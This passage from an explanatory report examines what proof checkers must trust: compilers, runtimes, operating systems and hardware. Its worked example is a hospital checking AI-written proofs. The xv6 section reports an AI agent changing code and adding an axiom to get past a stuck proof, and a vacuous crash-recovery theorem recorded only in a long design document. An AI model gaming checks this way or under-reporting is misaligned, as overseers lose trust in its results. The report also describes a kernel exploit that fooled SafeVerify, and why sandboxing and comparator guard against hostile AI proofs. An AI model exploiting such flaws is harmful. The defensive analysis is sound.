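CompCert itself must also become machine code. Coq's extraction tool removes the proofs and prints the rest as an OCaml program, which the unverified OCaml compiler compiles. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extraction bug that could make CompCert produce wrong code. They are slightly worried about the OCaml code that CompCert calls, because an OCaml function can return different results for the same input, while Coq assumes that a function always returns the same one. Coq can therefore prove that two calls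 agree when in the running program they do not. They think this mismatch is unlikely to make CompCert produce wrong code, but they cannot rule it out. Lean's cached equality test caused trouble in much the same way.

Most of the reported bugs were in CompCert's last stage, where unproved code expands some complex operations into several instructions and prints the result as text. CompCert printed the inputs of some multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. On four types of processor, an error in the code for copying memory could produce a wrong program without warning. An assembler and linker from outside CompCert then turn the text into the final machine code, so users have to trust these too. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, also sells a tool that checks the final code against CompCert's output for some processors.

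The theorem also depends on an instruction-set model and on assumptions about memory. CompCert assumes that a program's requests for memory always succeed. In theory, an optimisation with a valid proof could therefore remove a checker's test for running out of memory. An attacker could then exploit the missing test by sending an enormous certificate. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does this.

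None of the bugs they discuss were in the verified parts. The Csmith tests had shown the same pattern. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert's unproved front end that silently produced wrong code. In one, comparing −1 with either 0 or 1 gave the wrong result. They also found that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, though the assembler caught the resulting errors. After the developers extended the proofs to more of the front end, the version of CompCert then under development was the only compiler in the study in which testing found no wrong code, after about six CPU-years.

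This is impressive evidence for verified compilers, but weaker evidence for proof checkers than for some other software. In 2011 Csmith did not generate programs with recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and proof checkers use both constantly. Like Coq's developers, Monniaux and Boulmé assume honest users, so their confidence would not extend to a compiler that an untrusted AI both wrote and proved correct.

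*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes how engineers use CompCert to compile control software for nuclear plants, where errors could be very serious. They strictly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions, and Rocq rechecks the proof whenever anyone builds the compiler from source.

### A proof that includes the runtime

CakeML, the verified version of ML on which Candle runs, closes several of these gaps. Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens presented it in 2014. Its proof, in HOL4, extends from reading the program text through code generation to the bytes of machine code. It also covers memory management and large-number arithmetic, where Lean's runtime and GMP had faults. The theorem allows a program to stop early if it runs out of memory. This is harmless for a checker as long as nobody treats stopping early as acceptance.

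CakeML's developers also ran their compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, as a calculation in the logic, so that they did not have to compile it with an unverified compiler. This produced the compiler's machine code and a theorem that the code implements the compiler correctly. Users still have to trust HOL4, the instruction-set model and the code that connects a CakeML program to the operating system.

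In 2018, Kumar and colleagues argued that other verification projects should produce machine code in this way instead of printing OCaml or a similar language. Monniaux and Boulmé are not convinced that this is safer. They accept that extraction adds a lot to the TCB, but point out that OCaml's compiler has far more users than a specialised one, so ordinary use tests it more thoroughly. They also note that it is hard to describe a processor's instructions correctly. CakeML once had the same kind of problem as CompCert with oversized numbers in instructions, but on a different processor.

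Their argument is stronger for accidental errors than for attacks. Ordinary use was unlikely to reveal the overflow in Lean's reference count because almost no normal program makes two billion references to one object, but an attacker would do so on purpose. For a checker that must withstand hostile certificates, a proof that covers the runtime is therefore stronger evidence than a long record of ordinary use.

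### Checking the compiler's output

Another approach is to use an ordinary compiler and prove that it translated one program correctly. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, chose this for their C code. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, on why the developers did not use CompCert. CompCert's proof is in a different logic from seL4's, and its assumptions about the meaning of C might differ. If the two proofs assumed different meanings for the C code, they could not be combined, even if each was correct.

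Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein described the method in 2013. In outline, it has three steps:

1. **Translate the machine code.** A tool in HOL4 uses an instruction-set model to turn the machine code of each function into a mathematical description.
2. **Translate the C code.** Another tool produces a similar description of the C function, using the same definition of C as the existing proofs about seL4.
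3. **Compare them.** Automated solvers search for an input on which the two descriptions disagree. For loops, the tool finds points at which the two versions correspond and proves by induction that they stay in agreement.

If gcc miscompiles seL4, the comparison should fail, and the developers know not to use the compiled code. Sewell and colleagues worked with gcc 4.5.1, the version that had miscompiled Soós's program. They could check all the C functions in the earlier proof at gcc's first optimisation level, and most of seL4 at the second.

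seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* therefore takes the compiler and linker off the list of things to trust, provided that the processor type and compiler settings are ones the tool supports. An older seL4 page lists ARM and 64-bit RISC-V processors, with moderate optimisation. The method does not cover seL4's hand-written assembly code.

The developers acknowledge that two of their solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, give less assurance than Isabelle or HOL4. This is a weakness because the comparison succeeds when a solver reports that no counterexample exists, and a miscompiled MiniSat could report that by mistake. The compilers that built the solvers therefore remain in the TCB unless a separate program checks certificates for the solvers' answers, as Philipp's verified checkers do.

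The hospital needs only one checker, so it could use this approach and repeat the comparison whenever the checker changed, without needing a theorem like CompCert's that covers every C program. But the approach would be harder to apply to Lean's official kernel than to seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of C written with verification in mind. Lean's kernel has perhaps twice as many lines of C++, and it also needs a runtime and GMP.

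### Compiling with several compilers

The hospital could also compile one checker with two unrelated compilers and accept a certificate only if both compiled versions accept it. A compiler bug would then matter only if both compilers introduced errors that let the same false proof through.

Compilers seem to fail more independently than the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result for a Csmith program. They suggest that this is because most compiler bugs are in stages that work on an intermediate form of the program, which differs greatly between compilers. Two compiled versions of the checker would still share any mistake in its source code. The tests were random, so they are weak evidence about whether a deliberate search could find a program that two compilers get wrong in the same way.

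Programs written in different languages can still depend on the same compiler code. Lean translates programs into C, which it normally compiles with clang. Clang and the standard Rust compiler both use LLVM to generate machine code, so a bug in LLVM could affect both con-leche and con-ron, though probably in different places. Languages can also share libraries. Haskell's main compiler normally uses GMP for large numbers, as Lean does.

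### Thompson's backdoor and Wheeler's test

Besides accidental bugs, a compiler can contain a deliberate backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how to hide one so that it doesn't appear in any source code.

Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so developers use the existing compiler to build the next version. Suppose an attacker wants Lean's kernel to accept every proof that contains a secret name:

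1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that when it compiles Lean's kernel, it adds this exception.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that when the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the new one.
3. The attacker builds the altered compiler, installs it, and restores the original source code.

Anyone who now reads the compiler's source finds nothing wrong. But if they compile that source with the installed compiler, the new compiler also contains the backdoor. The kernel's source is also clean, and any proof about it is still valid. Ordinary tests would pass too, unless one happened to use the secret name.

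David A. Wheeler developed a test for such backdoors, called diverse double-compiling, and set it out in full in a 2009 dissertation. It requires a second compiler for the same language, which may be slow or old:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. Call the result *X*.
2. Compile the same source code with *X*. Call the result *Y*.
3. Compare *Y* with the suspect compiler, byte for byte.

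*X* and the suspect compiler contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if both follow the source code, they should translate any given program in the same way. The suspect compiler was built from this source by a copy of itself, and *Y* was built from the same source by *X*, so *Y* should match the suspect compiler exactly. A backdoor in the suspect compiler will be missing from *Y* unless the second compiler inserted the same one.

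Wheeler applied the test to gcc, using Intel's compiler as the second compiler, and used it to detect a planted backdoor in a Lisp compiler. In 2022, Nathanaëlle Courant, Julien Lepiller and Gabriel Scherer used the same method to rule out such a backdoor in a version of the OCaml compiler. This matters for proof checking because Rocq, HOL Light and CompCert all depend on OCaml.

The test works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. Even then, it shows only that the compiler matches its source code. If the source code contains an ordinary bug, *Y* and the suspect compiler will both have it.

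Lean's compiler is largely written in Lean. To build it, developers start from C code that an earlier version generated and that they keep alongside the source code. A backdoor could pass from version to version in this C code. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, it would be in text that people could read, though they probably won't because there is so much of it. Wheeler's test would need a second Lean compiler, and only one is in general use.

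### What protects Lean's checkers today

None of the 36 checkers in Breitner's Lean Kernel Arena was written in C or ML, so neither CompCert nor CakeML can compile any of them directly. Someone could try using CompCert to compile the C code that Lean generates from con-leche. But much of Lean's runtime is in C++ and supports concurrent programs, and Monniaux and Boulmé note that CompCert has no notion of concurrency. The arena does not list a validated binary like seL4's for any checker.

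The main protection is therefore to run checkers that use different languages and runtimes:

| Checker | Language | Source of the machine code | Uses Lean's runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | clang, through LLVM | Yes |
| lean4lean | Lean | Lean's compiler, then clang, through LLVM | Yes |
| con-leche | Lean | Lean's compiler, then clang, through LLVM | Yes |
| nanoda | Rust | Rust's compiler, through LLVM | No |
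| con-ron | Rust | Rust's compiler, through LLVM | No |
| tenet | C# | Microsoft's .NET system | No |

The first five of these are part of `lake check --paranoid`, so a false proof that exploits Lean's runtime would still have to pass nanoda and con-ron.

The hospital could reduce its dependence on LLVM by adding the proof checker tenet. In late November, Breitner's arena showed tenet giving the right answer on all 247 tests with a required answer and taking 47 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib. But tenet depends on .NET, which is itself a large system that an ordinary compiler has to build.

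The arena also lists con-agua, a checker in x86-64 assembly language that needs only an assembler. It accepts, rejects and declines the same numbers of tests as con-leche, and checks Mathlib in 11 minutes. The arena's table does not indicate whether anyone has proved the assembly code correct. In *evm.asm*, an early experiment in software for the Ethereum blockchain, developers write RISC-V code directly and prove it correct in Lean. A proof checker built this way would have a theorem about its actual instructions and need no compiler.

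## The operating system and the isolation of the checker

Even a checker with flawless machine code needs an operating system to start it. At the core of the operating system is the operating-system kernel, which runs in a privileged mode of the processor and controls all memory and devices. Ordinary programs run in separate processes and have to ask the operating-system kernel for anything outside their own memory. The hospital's proof checker needs the operating system to do four things:

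- load the checker the hospital chose, and run its instructions and no others;
- deliver the statement and the certificate unchanged;
- keep other processes out of the checker's memory;
- report the verdict truthfully.

If a disk error garbles the certificate, a sound checker rejects it and no harm is done. A garbled statement is more dangerous, because the checker might correctly accept a proof about a different dose limit. The worst case is another process writing to the checker's memory, where changing a single value could turn "reject" into "accept". This is a real risk because Lean normally runs code written by the proof's author.

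### Why proof code needs a process of its own

A Lean file can define new tactics, and Lean runs them when it builds the file. These tactics can do anything the user's account allows, such as deleting files or changing other programs. In an ordinary build, they also share a process with Lean's checking kernel, and the operating system does not protect one part of a process from another.

In July 2026, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a flaw that a hostile program could exploit only from inside the checking kernel's own process. The Lean Language Reference notes that a program running there already has more direct methods. For example, it can use Lean's low-level functions to add an unchecked theorem to the accepted ones.

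Running the check in a new process is not enough if that process also receives the hostile data. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a short file that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem. Its code created an object that Lean treated as a natural number, although its contents did not represent any natural number. The checking kernel's built-in code for comparing numbers then gave contradictory answers about the object, and the theorem followed from the contradiction. Lean's list of axioms for the result looked normal.

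Two tools that recheck Lean proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the file. They read Lean's compiled proof files, which Lean loads straight into memory, so the malformed object was loaded unchanged. A third tool, comparator, exports the proof as text and reads the text back. This turned the object into an ordinary number, and the proof failed.

SafeVerify's developer blocked this exploit within six hours. But Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, replied to Hanson that the numbers were "a red herring". The checking kernel assumes that ordinary Lean code created every expression it receives, and a hostile compiled file can break that assumption in many ways. For instance, each expression carries a hash code, a number that the equality test uses as a shortcut, and the checking kernel uses the stored value without checking it. Böving advises against ever loading compiled files from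 an untrusted source, and suspects that Rocq's checking kernel has a similar weakness.

### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes between honest and malicious proofs. A proof is honest if its author is trying to produce a valid one, even if the proof or its tactics contain mistakes. It is malicious if its code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual counts unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious.

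This rule makes sense even for AI systems that are not deceptive, since training that rewards accepted proofs can also reward exploits. The rule will always apply to the hospital's certificate, because the point of a certificate is that nobody has to review it.

For honest proofs, it is usually enough that Lean reports no errors and the theorem uses only standard axioms. For proofs that may be malicious, the manual recommends always using comparator. This advice has become stricter since the Lean Language Reference for Lean 4.31, which reserved comparator for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes and "unaligned AI". LeanEval, a benchmark from Lean's developers, now also uses comparator, and counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the solution.

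### How comparator checks an untrusted proof

The hospital first writes a challenge file, which states the theorem about the pump's dose and leaves the proof blank. The AI supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Lean's *Comparator* page describes what happens next:

1. Comparator builds the challenge file in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the machine.
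2. It exports the result as text, also in a sandbox.
3. It builds and exports the solution file in the same way.
4. It compares the two exports. Everything that the theorem's statement depends on must be the same in both.
5. It checks that the proof uses only axioms the hospital allows.
6. It sends the solution to Lean's checking kernel and, if the hospital wishes, to nanoda as well.

The fourth step prevents a trick that no checking kernel could detect. The AI's file might define "dose" as the number zero and then give a valid proof that the dose never exceeds the limit, which would establish nothing about the pump.

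For comparator's guarantee to hold, the hospital must trust the challenge file and everything it imports. It must not have compiled the AI's files on that machine before, because code in those files could have altered the challenge, and it must not run comparator from an administrator's account. The sandbox must also work. Comparator uses a program called landrun, which relies on Linux to enforce the restrictions, so Lean's developers count the operating system and the hardware as part of what users must trust. Their recommended command includes a workaround for a known vulnerability in landrun.

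The sandbox is also fairly loose. The AI's code cannot use the network, but it can read every file on the machine, so the hospital should keep patient records on another machine. The code can also write to the special files that Linux uses to expose devices, which worried Böving.

It would be safer never to run the AI's code on the server. A separate machine could build the proof, export it as text, and send the server only that text. The server would still have to compare the statement with the hospital's own, but it would no longer have to isolate a hostile process. The checker would still depend on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code, including device drivers, file systems and network code. Much of this code runs with full privileges, so a single mistake in it could corrupt the checker's memory.

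### What seL4's developers have proved

A microkernel is an operating-system kernel that keeps only a few basic functions for itself, such as switching between processes, passing messages and controlling access to memory, and leaves most other work to ordinary processes. The best-documented verified example is seL4. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described a proof in Isabelle that seL4's C code implements its specification. At the time, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

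The proof connects three descriptions of seL4. The most abstract describes what each operation does but leaves some choices open, such as which of the ready processes the scheduler runs next. The second specifies the data structures and the exact scheduling rule. The third is the C code. Klein and colleagues matched the descriptions step by step, much as in CompCert's proof, to show that the C code cannot do anything that the abstract description rules out.

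In the proof, user programs may make any change to the memory they can access, so the result also covers hostile programs. For some configurations, seL4 also has a proof of integrity, meaning that one program cannot modify another's data without authorisation. If the hospital ran the AI's code and the checker as separate processes with no shared memory, the integrity proof would protect the checker.

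How much the seL4 proofs cover depends on the processor. According to seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V versions have security proofs and proofs down to the machine code. For x86, the type of processor in most servers, the proof covers only the C code, so the hospital would have to trust the compiler again. The proofs also cover only a single processor core. According to seL4's documentation, verification of the multicore version was an unfunded background activity in early 2025.

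A server also needs programs that seL4 leaves out, such as a file system. These run as ordinary processes and cannot write to the checker's memory without permission. But a faulty file system could give the checker the wrong statement, and a faulty display program could show the wrong verdict.

### What seL4's proofs assume

seL4's developers publish a list of assumptions behind the proofs. Suppose the hospital runs its checker on seL4, with the AI's code in another process on the same machine.

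seL4 includes about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, and a similar amount on other processors, mainly to enter and exit the kernel and to access hardware directly. Whenever seL4 interrupts the checker, this code saves the processor's registers and later restores them. If it restored one incorrectly, the checker might treat two different expressions as equal and accept a false proof about the pump.

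The proofs assume that the processor and memory behave as modeled, that nobody has tampered with them, and that they stay within their operating conditions. If the processor got one comparison wrong, the checker could approve an unsafe controller even if all the software was correct.

**Cache and address-translation management.** Each process uses its own set of memory addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations using page tables that seL4 maintains. The processor keeps recent translations in a small store, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), so seL4 must clear the old translation when it moves a page of memory from one process to another. The proofs assume that seL4 manages the TLB and the memory caches correctly. The developers don't give a separate size for this code, but 9 of the 16 hardware functions that Klein and colleagues list deal with caches or address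 translation. If seL4 failed to clear an old translation, the AI's process could keep writing to a page that now belonged to the checker and change the dose limit in the statement.

**Boot code.** The proofs start once seL4 is in memory and in a consistent initial state. About 1,200 lines of boot code bring it to that state. The current proofs do not cover this code, though the developers verified the design of an earlier version. If the boot code mistakenly gave the AI's process access to the checker's memory, seL4 would allow that access from then on. Some configurations have a verified program that sets up processes and their permissions, but it also depends on seL4 having started correctly.

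**Virtual memory.** The developers have proved that seL4 uses address translation correctly to separate programs. But seL4's own memory accesses also go through translation, while the model of its C code treats memory as one simple block. Klein and colleagues justify this by proving that certain conditions always hold, such as every address space containing the same fixed region for seL4's own data. The proof does not guarantee that their list of conditions is complete. If one is missing, seL4 might write its own data over the checker's and corrupt the verdict on the pump.

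**Devices with direct memory access.** Disk controllers and network cards often write to memory without going through the processor, and the page tables do not restrict these writes. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly. On the seL4 mailing list, a user pointed out that a program with control of a disk controller could make it write to any physical address. The reply was that seL4 cannot in general prevent this, so the system's builder must ensure that the assumption holds. The hospital's certificate may well arrive through a network card, and a faulty driver could make the card write it over the checker's code. A component called an IOMMU can limit which memory devices can access, but in early 2025 seL4's support for it was unverified.

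**Side channels.** The proof that programs cannot learn each other's secrets covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing. A timing leak would affect only secrecy, so it would not make the checker accept a false proof. It could still matter if the server signed approved controllers with a secret key and pumps accepted anything with a valid signature. An attacker who worked out the key from timing could sign an unsafe controller and bypass the checker.

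The proofs also assume that Isabelle's logic is consistent and that the tools checked these proofs correctly. The developers consider the other assumptions much more likely to cause problems, and their experience supports this. They report on seL4's proofs page that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009. In the same period, tests and use revealed small defects in every class of unverified code, including boot code and assumptions about the hardware. An attacker trying to get into the checker would have good reason to start with the same classes.

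### A proof about xv6's compiled code

In September 2026, two MIT researchers announced a proof that removes several of these assumptions. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system that was not designed with verification in mind. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. Unlike seL4's verified version, it runs on several cores and includes a file system and a disk driver.

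The theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled operating-system kernel, so users don't need to trust the compiler. (seL4's developers achieve this on some processors by comparing the machine code with the C code.) The theorem rests on RISC-V International's official instruction-set model, written in Sail, which breaks each instruction into smaller steps, such as translating an address and fetching the instruction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, devices and power failures. Another core or the disk controller may act between any two of these steps.

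There are too many possible orderings to consider one by one, so the researchers used concurrent separation logic. In this logic, a proof about a piece of code must show that the code owns the registers and memory locations it uses. Suppose a lock protects a counter. A core that acquires the lock gains ownership of the counter, and must give up that ownership when it releases the lock. While one core owns the counter, no other core can read or change it, so the proof can treat the code as if it ran alone. The proof fails if code accesses the counter without holding the lock.

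The main theorem guarantees that if a user types `echo hello world`, xv6 can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages on the console. A similar theorem about a proof checker could guarantee that the console shows "accept" only for a valid certificate. Someone would first have to prove the checker's machine code correct, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for `echo` and several other programs.

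Users can also run unverified programs in a sandbox. The theorem still protects the operating-system kernel and all files except open ones the program inherits, but it guarantees nothing about the console until the next restart. A sandboxed program can keep its access to the console and print a false prompt or a false "accept". If the hospital ran the AI's code this way, it would have to restart the machine before trusting any verdict on the console.

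### Bugs the proof exposed

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found ten bugs in xv6's operating-system kernel, one in a user program, one in the Sail model and one in the tool that translates the model into Lean. Several would have affected the four things a checker needs:

- **Loading the program:** xv6 did not clear old instructions from the processor's instruction cache. After it loaded a new program, the processor could still run instructions from an earlier program that had used the same memory.
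- **Delivering the data:** if a write to a file failed halfway, the file could show part of the new data for a while and then go back to the old.
- **Isolation:** in the Sail model, one core could restore a page-table entry that another core had just removed. A process might then regain access to memory it had lost. The model's developers agreed that this was a real error.
- **Reporting the verdict:** messages from the operating-system kernel and output from programs could collide and overflow the console's buffer.

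Testing had missed another bug, in the boot code, because developers had tested xv6 only on the emulator QEMU, whose initial page-table setting differs from the one in the RISC-V specification. On hardware that followed the specification, xv6 would have encountered interruptions it could not handle.

### AI agents and the theorem's wording

The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. AI agents running Anthropic's Claude models wrote almost 1.3 million of them, and tools generated the rest. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000. Because the theorem is about particular bytes, any change to xv6's source code requires new proofs, but the median update took an agent only 35 minutes. The hospital could therefore install a security fix and soon have a proof that covers it.

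Rocq's kernel checks the proofs, but people must still read the theorem and its assumptions. One agent, stuck on a proof because of a bug it had not noticed, changed xv6's code and added an axiom to get around the problem. In another case, the theorem about crash recovery established nothing about recovery, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

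The main theorem is stated using 4,627 lines of the researchers' own definitions and about 21,000 lines of the translated Sail model. That is much less than 1.6 million lines, but still a lot to read. A mistake in a definition could leave the hospital with a valid proof about the wrong machine.

### What xv6's users still have to trust

Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their models by running 77 short programs on a physical RISC-V board, a simulated processor and QEMU, though not every test could run on all three. They found 35 discrepancies. For instance, their disk model handled requests in the order they arrived, while QEMU's disk sometimes reordered them. They changed the model and repaired the proof.

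The Sail model describes one TLB design with 64 entries, and real processors can keep translations that this design would have discarded. The memory model is also stricter than RISC-V requires, so the theorem does not cover processors that reorder memory accesses more freely.

| seL4's assumption | Size in seL4 | Status in the xv6 proof |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM | Removed |
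| Hardware is correct | Not applicable | Kept |
| Cache and TLB management is correct | No separate figure | Mostly removed, but only for the modelled TLB and instruction cache |
| Boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines | Removed, provided the right bytes are in memory at power-on |
| Informal argument about virtual memory is complete | Not applicable | Removed |
| Devices with direct memory access behave properly | Not applicable | Narrowed: the driver has a proof, but the disk controller must match its model |
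| No side channels outside the model | Not applicable | Not relevant, because there is no proof of secrecy |
| Logic and proof tools are sound | Not applicable | Kept, with Rocq instead of Isabelle |

Users of xv6 must also trust the tool that translates the Sail model into Rocq, a Python script that copies the compiled bytes into Rocq, and the Rocq command that lists a theorem's axioms. The theorem does not guarantee that xv6 ever produces output. This matters little for a checker, because the hospital does not install a controller if the checker gives no verdict.

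For now, the hospital could not simply move its Lean checkers to xv6, because they rely on much larger operating systems for services that xv6 lacks, such as running several threads in one process. A small checker that reads a file and prints one word would suit xv6 better.

Rocq ran on an ordinary, unverified operating system when it checked the xv6 proof. But anyone can recheck this fixed proof on a different system, as with con-leche's soundness proof. A full build takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since had an agent port the whole development to Lean, so a flaw in Rocq's checking kernel could hide a gap in the proof only if Lean's kernel also failed to catch it.

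## The processor and memory that run the checker

The proofs about seL4 and xv6 both assume that the hardware works correctly. For the hospital's server, this assumption combines four claims:

1. **Model:** the instruction-set model behind the proofs matches the processor's manual.
2. **Design:** the circuit design does what the instruction-set model describes.
3. **Manufacture:** the chip in the server matches the circuit design.
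4. **Surroundings:** the chip and its memory keep behaving as digital devices, with every signal a clear 0 or 1, despite heat, radiation, voltage changes and interference.

Proof can settle whether the circuit design implements the instruction-set model, because both are mathematical objects. It can only indirectly support the claim that the model matches the manual, because the manual is in English. The claims about the chip's manufacture and surroundings concern physical objects, so the evidence for them comes from testing chips and counting failures.

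### From the manual to the instruction-set model

*Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* (Bourgeat, Clester and colleagues, 2021) describes a RISC-V model transcribed from the English manual. One example is JALR, an instruction that lets a program jump elsewhere and come back later. According to the manual, the processor computes the target address by adding a fixed offset to the number in one register and setting the lowest bit of the sum to 0. It writes the address of the following instruction, where the program will resume, to another register. If the target is not a multiple of four, the processor raises an exception.

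The model has to be more exact than the manual's passage. If a program uses the same register to compute the jump target and to store the return address, the model reads the register before overwriting it, because in the opposite order the program would jump to the wrong place. The passage also leaves open whether the processor still writes the return address when it raises the exception, and in the model it does not.

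A wrong choice here, or an omission like the one in CompCert's PowerPC model, could make a proof about the checker's machine code useless on real chips. People can look for such errors by comparing models from different groups. Bourgeat and colleagues generated a minimal circuit from their model, and other groups checked that it agreed with their own RISC-V models.

Another remedy is to make a formal model official, as RISC-V International has done with the Sail model. According to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025), groups that propose new RISC-V instructions must now add them to the Sail model before ratification, though some extensions have received waivers. The paper generates its processor's specification from the Sail model, because a large hand-written one would itself have needed a lot of checking. But an official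 model can also be wrong, as the error in Sail's page-table handling showed.

The Sail model also covers only a single core and does not define what a read from memory returns. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a memory model that represents memory as a log of all writes so far. In this model, a core may read a value that another core has already replaced, as can happen on real multicore chips. A mistake in the memory model could affect any checker that runs on several threads, as con-leche can.

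### Processors with machine-checked proofs

In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Lööw, Kumar and colleagues connected the CakeML compiler to Silver, a simple 32-bit processor that they designed and proved correct in HOL4. The design is written in Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits. Roughly, they proved that for every number *k* of instructions there is a number *m* of clock cycles after which the circuit's registers and memory match those of the instruction-set model after *k* instructions.

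Combined with CakeML's theorem, this gives a guarantee about a particular program running on the Verilog design, with no operating system in between. One of the programs Lööw and colleagues ran is a checker for OpenTheory, a format for exchanging proofs between HOL systems. CakeML's theorem allows a program to stop early when memory runs out, which may leave only the first part of the correct output. If the possible outputs were "accepted" and "accepted with unproved assumptions", stopping early could turn the second into the first, so a hospital using such a checker should make sure that neither verdict begins with the other.

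The theorem ends at the Verilog design. Lööw and colleagues put the design on an FPGA, a chip with circuits that users can configure. They list what remains trusted:

- the program that prints the Verilog text;
- the commercial tool that turns this text into a configuration for the FPGA;
- the FPGA itself, the memory module and some extra Verilog that connects them;
- an ARM processor running Linux, which loaded the memory and displayed the output.

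Linux could therefore still have changed a verdict before it reached the screen, though the researchers note that a simple display would avoid this dependence on Linux. Researchers have since verified a tool that translates Verilog for some FPGAs.

Silver took about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two to three seconds. At that ratio, a check that takes 100 seconds on the Intel processor would take about a week on Silver.

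While connecting the two proofs, Lööw and colleagues tried to prove that a real design met the assumptions of CakeML's earlier theorem, and they discovered a mistake. The assumptions about how programs align data in memory contradicted one another, so no machine could satisfy them and, strictly speaking, the theorem guaranteed nothing. Nobody had noticed the mistake before, but it was easy to fix.

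*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that switches a light on and off in response to network messages. The system uses the existing RISC-V instruction set. A single Coq proof covers its application, device drivers, compiler (for a language called Bedrock2) and processor, which is designed in Kami, a framework for describing hardware inside Coq. The proof stops at the Kami design, which tools outside the proof then turn into a circuit, although MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* page describes the theorem's scope as "everything digital".

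Such a theorem also removes the instruction-set model from the trusted computing base (TCB). Erbsen's 2023 thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, argues for proving both sides of every interface and then stating a final theorem that does not mention the interface. Suppose the model describes the JALR instruction incorrectly. The compiler and processor proofs both use this model, so the processor will have the same incorrect behavior that the compiler expects, and the light will still switch correctly. The processor would not conform to the RISC-V manual, but the theorem about the whole system would still hold.

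The hospital gets this benefit only if it runs its checker on a processor with such a proof. Intel and AMD use formal methods on parts of their designs, but no public theorem covers a whole processor of the kind used in ordinary servers. A group in the United States had a verified processor manufactured in the early 1990s, and a later German project verified a more complex design that could execute instructions out of order. Lööw and colleagues cite the controversy over Viper, a British processor, as a reason that anyone who calls a processor verified should state the lowest level of the design that the proof covers.

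### A chip design with three checkers

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports how one person directed a small group of AI agents from application code to a chip design in five weeks. The design includes a RISC-V processor, and agents running Anthropic's Claude models wrote the hardware descriptions and the proofs.

Three different tools check the hardware design. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the parts of the design that a Lean program generates. A SAT-based equivalence checker compares those parts with the Verilog that the chip-design tools read, and later compares the Verilog with the finished list of gates and wires. Hickey calls the remaining check a synthesis miter, which feeds the same inputs to two versions of a circuit and checks whether their outputs differ.

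Lean's kernel could not check everything because no general tool existed for importing Verilog into Lean. The hospital would therefore have to trust the solver behind the equivalence checks, as seL4's developers rely on solvers to check its compiled code. The three checkers, each built by a different agent, gave conflicting results twice during the project, and the agents had to trace and resolve the differences.

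The proofs also cover only part of the chip. The design first submitted for manufacture, in August 2026, had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Of these, 288, or about 32 percent, came from parts that Lean's kernel had checked. In the revised design, the checked parts are arithmetic units and the circuits that move data to and from them. Agents wrote other parts directly, including the RISC-V core. For those parts, an equivalence check can show that the gates match the Verilog, but not that the Verilog is right.

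No physical chip existed when Hickey wrote, and delivery is expected in May 2027. Hickey's method allows a theorem to rest on a stated assumption from another field, such as semiconductor physics.

### Why a timing leak does not change the verdict

Silver's theorem guarantees that some number *m* of clock cycles is enough, but does not fix *m*. A processor could therefore satisfy the theorem and still take longer whenever a secret key contained many 1s. Anyone who could time that processor would learn something about the key. A proof that rules this out needs a model that includes time. Kôika, MIT CSAIL's successor to Kami, tracks each clock cycle, and its developers have used it to prove protection against timing attacks.

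As with seL4, such a leak threatens only secrecy, because the verdict depends on the values the processor computes, not on how long it takes to compute them. A correct processor finds an error in a certificate whether the comparison takes one cycle or a hundred. Little of the checker's data needs to be secret anyway, since the certificate comes from the AI and the statement and the checker's code can be public.

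Timing can still help an attacker prepare a different attack. For example, small differences in access times can reveal which data lies in neighbouring rows of a memory chip, and an attacker can use this information in the Rowhammer attack described below.

### Processors that silently compute wrong results

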